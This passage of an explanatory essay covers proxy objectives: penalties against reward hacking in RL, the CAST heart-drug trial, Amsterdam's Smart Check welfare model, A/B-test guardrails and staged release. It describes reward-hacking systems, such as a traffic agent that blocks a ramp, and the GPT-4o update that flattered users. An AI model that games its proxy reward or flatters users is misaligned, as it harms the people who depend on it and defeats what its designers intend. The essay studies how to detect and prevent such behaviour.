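Training on the proxy alone made the result about 25 times worse than ordinary driving. With the penalty, the system achieved 84% of the improvement that training on the true objective would have brought. It achieved 86% in a simulation of insulin treatment but only 11% in the pandemic simulation, where the best possible strategy was far better than the ordinary one. Even there, the penalty prevented the large loss caused by optimising the proxy alone.

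Developers of language models already use a related penalty, which compares how likely the new and old models are to take each action. Pan and colleagues' detectors made a similar comparison. This simpler penalty did nearly as well in traffic, with a score of −1.29, but brought no real improvement over ordinary behaviour in the insulin and pandemic simulations. A system that gives slightly less insulin at each step always seems to act normally, while the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. D also accounts for the situations a system gets into, so it rises as the patient's condition changes.

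In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) reran the method in traffic and four other settings and found that it sometimes still led systems into situations that ordinary behaviour never produced. In theory, D is infinite in those situations, but the network that estimates D had received too little training to detect this. Training the network more thoroughly greatly reduced the problem.

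Their most important criticism is that Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best result on the true objective, which designers can't do when that objective is unknown. The −1.15 is therefore what the method can achieve with a well-chosen setting, and a designer who doesn't know the true objective might get a worse result. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the penalty on D worked over a wider range of settings than the penalty on actions did.

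Liu and colleagues' own version considers all the true objectives that would have the stated correlation with the proxy, and trains the system for the one on which it would do worst. This improved the worst-case results and remained competitive on the actual true objective. The method still requires an estimate of the correlation, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to make one.

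### The price of staying close

A system that stays near present practice will miss good solutions that are very different from it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the bound can fail to guarantee any improvement even when a better way of behaving exists and also scores better on the proxy. If the better way involves something that ordinary behaviour never includes, D is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. This would be true of a town's first roundabout, for example, even if roundabouts had saved many lives elsewhere.

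Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how often this matters. In four gridworlds, they compared a cautious system, whose behaviour they treated as ordinary, with a system that hacked its reward and a system trained on the true objective. They checked whether any λ would give the system trained on the true objective the highest score, using ten training runs, two measures of distance and two ways of choosing actions. A suitable λ existed in only 42 of the 160 cases, and in one gridworld there was never one, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack usually ruled out the best solution as well.

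That test is stricter than the bound Laidlaw and colleagues give, which is about doing no worse than ordinary behaviour. A system somewhere between the cautious one and the ideal one might still have scored highest. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested one of the four gridworlds, about watering tomatoes, with a different ordinary behaviour, and the penalty raised the true score from 5.86 to 9.17. The method's value evidently depends a great deal on how good the ordinary behaviour is.

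Opryshko and colleagues propose screening each new experience during training instead. Their method predicts how the system would behave with and without learning from the experience. It scores both predictions by what the system has learned to value so far, and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. In seven simulated tasks, the method did about as well as training on the true objective. But it needs some initial examples without hacking, and it can't reject a strategy that scores well by the system's current values. A traffic system that had learned to value average speed would probably accept the blocked ramp.

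Staying close to present practice also preserves its harms. Twenty people a year die on the invented town's roads, and a system that reproduced present practice exactly would have a D of zero and would not count as hacking. The American hospitals that selected patients by predicted cost would have a similar problem. If their past selections were used as the ordinary behaviour, the penalty would discourage a new system from choosing the sicker Black patients whom the old one had passed over.

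Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee also covers only true objectives that depend on the situations and actions in the model. If the model records vehicles but not the people who have given up cycling, the bound does not cover their loss. D might still rise because streets without bicycles look unusual, but only if the model includes bicycles.

Harm can also build up slowly if designers keep updating their idea of ordinary behaviour. Suppose a system reduces bicycle trips by 5% each year, and the designers compare each year's traffic only with the year before. No single year looks unusual, but after ten years 40% of the trips have gone. Comparing the system with the original traffic as well would reveal the decline, though it would also flag every improvement the town had made since.

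## What can a trial with real people show before full release?

To find out whether longer waits at red lights put people off cycling, a city can lengthen the waits in one district and count the cyclists. The trial shows how people behave, which the designers of a simulator have to guess in advance. A trial can also measure harm to people who never chose to use the system, such as an ambulance crew stuck behind a driverless taxi. Medicine has long used such trials, and one of the best known discredited a proxy that doctors had been using to guide treatment.

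### Heart drugs that improved the proxy

After a heart attack, the damaged heart often produces extra beats, in which one of its chambers contracts before it has filled. Patients with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* explains why treatment seemed sensible. Extra beats can turn into fibrillation, a quivering that stops the heart from pumping, so drugs that suppressed the beats should have saved lives.

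The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. Twenty-seven clinical centres began assigning patients to treatments in June 1987, according to the registry record that Veeva reproduces. Patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. They all first took the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats were suppressed entered the main trial. These patients were randomly assigned to keep taking a drug or to get a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Since the drugs had already improved the proxy in all of them, the trial could test whether that improvement kept people alive.

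The researchers withdrew two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989 because too many patients taking them had died. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count of deaths after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | On a drug (755 patients) | On placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
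| All causes | 63 | 26 |

For about every 21 patients treated, the drugs killed one who would otherwise have survived the period (8.3% − 3.5% = 4.8%). A doctor with 20 such patients could not have noticed, because one or two deaths in a year are unremarkable after heart attacks. Watching for milder side effects would not have helped either, because fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups.

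The third drug, moricizine, went into a second trial, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the researchers now looked for patients at higher risk, within 90 days of a heart attack. They also included a comparison group from the first dose, which CAST couldn't do because everyone in it took the drugs at the start. They stopped CAST-II in August 1991, after moricizine caused extra deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

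Philosophers of medicine disagree about what the case shows. Jeremy Howick uses it to argue that statistical evidence is better than reasoning about mechanisms. Bennett Holman replies that drug companies' money had distorted the evidence, so the case is a poor test of such reasoning. The practical advice is less controversial. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) advises doctors to abandon treatments designed solely to suppress mild extra heartbeats after a heart attack.

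### Testing whether a proxy outcome can be trusted

Medical researchers still use proxies because waiting for deaths takes years. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard, under which a test of whether a treatment affects the proxy must also be a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Few proxies meet this standard, so researchers usually check two weaker conditions.

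One check is whether patients with better proxy readings do better. Extra heartbeats passed this check, since patients who had more of them died more often. The other check is whether treatments that improve the proxy more also save more lives, which takes several trials to establish. The table shows invented results for two proxies, each tested in four trials.

| Improvement in the proxy | Change in deaths, proxy A | Change in deaths, proxy B |
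|---|---|---|
| 10% | −5% | −8% |
| 20% | −11% | +12% |
| 30% | −14% | −15% |
| 40% | −21% | +3% |

If a new drug improves proxy A by 25%, it will probably cut deaths by about 13%. The same improvement in proxy B does not even indicate whether deaths will rise or fall. R², the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, is 0.98 for proxy A and almost zero for proxy B. Even proxy A could be misleading if the new drug works differently from the four already tested.

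Road engineers could run the same check on their proxies. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they are easier to count, but the two can move in opposite directions, as they did in the United States in 2020. An agency that wants to judge junctions by injuries, or by how often drivers brake hard, should first check whether the redesigns that most reduced that measure also prevented the most deaths.

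### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, welfare staff screen every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. It was supposed to send investigators fewer applications, with errors in a larger share of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) comes from an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The city gave them several versions of the model.

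The city took unusual care with the model. It chose a type whose workings people can follow, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model, officials assessed its effects on privacy and human rights. One employee would check each flagged application, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision.

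Officials also had to decide what fairness meant. They chose to compare the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of Dutch citizens. Another common measure, the share of flags that were wrong, showed bias against Dutch citizens instead. It was 39.6% for Dutch citizens and 33.3% for the other applicants.

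Before the pilot, the city ran this version on about a year of recent applications. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, until the gap nearly vanished. In internal tests, the new version was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

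The live pilot, in the spring and summer of 2023, covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and it was hardly any better at finding real problems. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than others, the reverse of the first version's bias. Journalists later found that it also wrongly flagged parents more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

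Investigations rose because the model predicted far too many problems. More than half of the past cases used to train it had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold for flagging would have fixed the rise in investigations, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

Chance may explain part of the difference. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 people. A 22% difference would then mean 44 women and 36 men, a gap of 8. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 9 (the square root of 80). The model would have to wrongly flag about 390 people, nearly a quarter of all applicants, for a 22% difference to stand out clearly from chance. A pilot of this size could reveal a large bias, but it could neither confirm nor rule out a moderate one.

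The city's verdict was milder than the journalists'. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Accounts differ on whether the pilot allowed a proper comparison. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports' technical account says the model had fully replaced the old process. The register describes employees checking applications that the model had already labelled. If that is what happened, the pilot had no equivalent of CAST's placebo group. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers alone would have provided one.

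In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because nobody could rule out discrimination. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing.

### Was Smart Check a success of testing?

The case for calling it one is that the city made specific claims, tested them on a limited number of people and ended the project when the claims failed. The city had claimed in its register that the model could pick out suspicious applications better than staff. The project cost about €535,000, including Deloitte's fee for advice, a tiny fraction of what Australia lost on Robodebt.

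One objection is that the pilot was unnecessary because the people most affected had already given the right answer. The Participation Council, which included benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that profiling every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought it wrong in principle to judge people by data about others' past behaviour, an objection that applies however accurate the model is. The Council's advice did improve the model, though, because it led the city to remove age and other variables.

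Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objects that stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. He says the city held the new system to a standard that it did not apply to the old one. This seems right, and it makes the missing comparison the pilot's most serious weakness. The pilot gave good reasons not to expand Smart Check, but it couldn't show that applicants were better off without it.

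Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the disagreement as being about whether careful design can make such systems acceptable at all. De Zwart also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but never apply. A pilot that covers only applicants can't show what happens to those people.

### Stopping limits in online experiments

Internet companies routinely run trials called *A/B tests*, in which a random share of users see a changed page and the rest see the old one. PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* describes a test in which the home-rental company Airbnb stopped showing guests the house rules at checkout. Bookings (the proxy) went up, but review ratings (a companion measure) went down, perhaps because some guests found out about the rules too late.

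Airbnb sets a limit for each companion measure in advance. If a test crosses the limit, people with a stake in that measure decide whether the test continues, so the team behind the change no longer decides alone. The limits caught about 25 experiments a month, and the company eventually stopped about five of them, according to InfoQ (2021). Airbnb can set looser limits for tests with few users, which would otherwise have to run much longer, but a small test may then have to do more damage before anyone reviews it.

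Spotify, the music streaming company, describes two kinds of rule for blocking a change. The simpler one blocks it if the data show that a companion measure gets clearly worse. The stricter one blocks it unless the data show that any loss is smaller than an agreed margin, such as a 1% increase in how often the app crashes. The results of a small trial may be too uncertain to show either, in which case the change passes the simpler rule but fails the stricter one.

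*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) simulates both rules. When a change did exactly as much harm as the margin, the simple rule let it through about 27% of the time. The strict rule let only about 5% of such changes through, but it also blocked about 20% of harmless ones. In larger trials, the simple rule let through only 8% of the harmful changes, and the strict rule blocked only 5% of the harmless ones. Analysts in the simulation could check the results up to 100 times during a test. Ordinary statistical tests would give many false alarms if used this way, so the rules have to account for repeated checks.

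Companies also try to make the limits hard to avoid. At Spotify, the required companion measures apply to every team that experiments on the app's home screen, where 58 teams ran 520 experiments in 2025. Spotify reports that it rolls back 42% of its changes, and regards this as a sign that testing works. Airbnb uses software that automatically shows a change to more users over time and can shut the experiment down.

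### How much can one district show?

Road trials face a harder statistical problem, because deaths are rare. Suppose the invented town redesigns the roads in one district, a typical tenth of its area. The district normally has 2 deaths, 9 million car trips and 1 million walks a year. The redesign is supposed to cut deaths by 30%, to an average of 1.4 a year.

| Deaths in the district in one year | Probability if the redesign does nothing | Probability if it cuts deaths by 30% |
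|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 25% |
| 1 | 27% | 35% |
| 2 | 27% | 24% |
| 3 or more | 32% | 17% |

The probabilities come from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events. Even a year without deaths is less than twice as likely with a redesign that works as with one that does nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of evidence, the council would need a trial long enough that about 75 deaths would be expected at the old risk. That would take almost 40 years in this district, or about one year if 40 similar towns ran the same trial.

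A loss of walks shows up much sooner. The district has about 2,740 walks a day, so a 10% drop is about 274 a day. If daily numbers typically vary by 15% with weather and day of the week, the four-week average varies by only about 3% (15% ÷ √28), so a 10% drop would be clear within a month. Bad weather can last for weeks, though, so the council should also count walks in the rest of the town for comparison.

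A harm can show up in a trial before a larger benefit does. Redesigning the district costs $4 million and should prevent 0.6 deaths a year, which the town values at $6 million, so the expected gain is $2 million. Subtracting $1.2 million for the 100,000 lost walks, at $12 each, still leaves $800,000 of it, but a council that reacted only to what the trial could measure would cancel the redesign.

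A better approach is to calculate the stopping limit before the trial. The redesign stops being worthwhile if it reduces walking in the district by more than about 167,000 walks a year, or 17%. Under Spotify's stricter rule, the council would continue only if the data showed that the loss was below 17%. A measured drop of 10% after four weeks would show this. The council would have to rely on evidence from other places for the number of deaths prevented. If it counted only casualties, the trial would not show whether people walked more or less.

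### Who is missing from a trial?

The people who would gain most from safer streets may have given up walking years ago. A count of walks would miss them, so the council would need a household survey to find them.

Results may also not apply to people unlike those in the trial. CAST's patients had all had a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's result to patients with other heart conditions, for whom they had no direct evidence of harm. Designers could also apply a successful trial too broadly, for example by assuming that results from a district of young commuters hold in one with many frail residents.

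A trial that covers a small area or a short period can miss other effects. Drivers who avoid the redesigned district may cause crashes just outside it, so the council should count casualties on the surrounding roads too. A trial can also miss benefits, because a cycle lane that ends at the district boundary may attract far fewer riders than a complete network would. Some changes, such as British children's loss of freedom, take longer than any ordinary trial.

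Consent is harder to obtain for a trial of a public system than for a drug trial, because pedestrians can't opt out of a new traffic system and people who need welfare can hardly refuse to apply. Smart Check's flags led to real investigations during the pilot. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. A trial therefore finds some harms by causing them on a small scale, which is a reason to offer compensation and a quick appeal to anyone affected.

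Calling something a trial can also be a way to avoid scrutiny. Lotte Houwing of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom told Vice that authorities introduce surveillance "under the guise of a pilot" to excuse a weak legal basis, and that the surveillance then tends to stay. A fixed end date would help, provided the system switches off on that date unless someone makes a case for keeping it.

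### Releasing a system in stages

Developers can extend a trial gradually, with more users or a larger area at each stage. This works only if bad results can stop the next stage. In April 2025 OpenAI ran small A/B tests of an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses, and the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI had not tested specifically for flattery before the release. It then promised to block future releases over such behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good.

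California also releases driverless cars in stages, from tests with a safety driver to a public service. Its Department of Motor Vehicles took Waymo off the freeways in November 2026 because it judged repeated entries into work zones to be an imminent hazard. Unlike a numerical limit, a judgement like this can cover harms that nobody listed in advance. But a numerical limit is harder to dispute afterwards, and the company knows beforehand what it has to achieve, so a regulator could use both.

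The size of a stage determines which harms it can rule out. As a rule of thumb, if an event hasn't happened in N miles, its rate is probably below 3 in N miles, with 95% confidence. A fleet that has driven 3 million miles without entering a work zone has therefore shown only that it does so less than about once per million miles. To show a rate below one in 10 million miles, it would have to drive 30 million miles without a case.

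This rule assumes that each mile is as risky in a large fleet as in a small one. In the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, however, the backlog formed because many Waymo cars sent help requests at once. A few cars could have driven for years without causing one. Before enlarging its fleet, a company could test for this by having all its parked cars send requests at once and measuring how long the last one waits for an answer.
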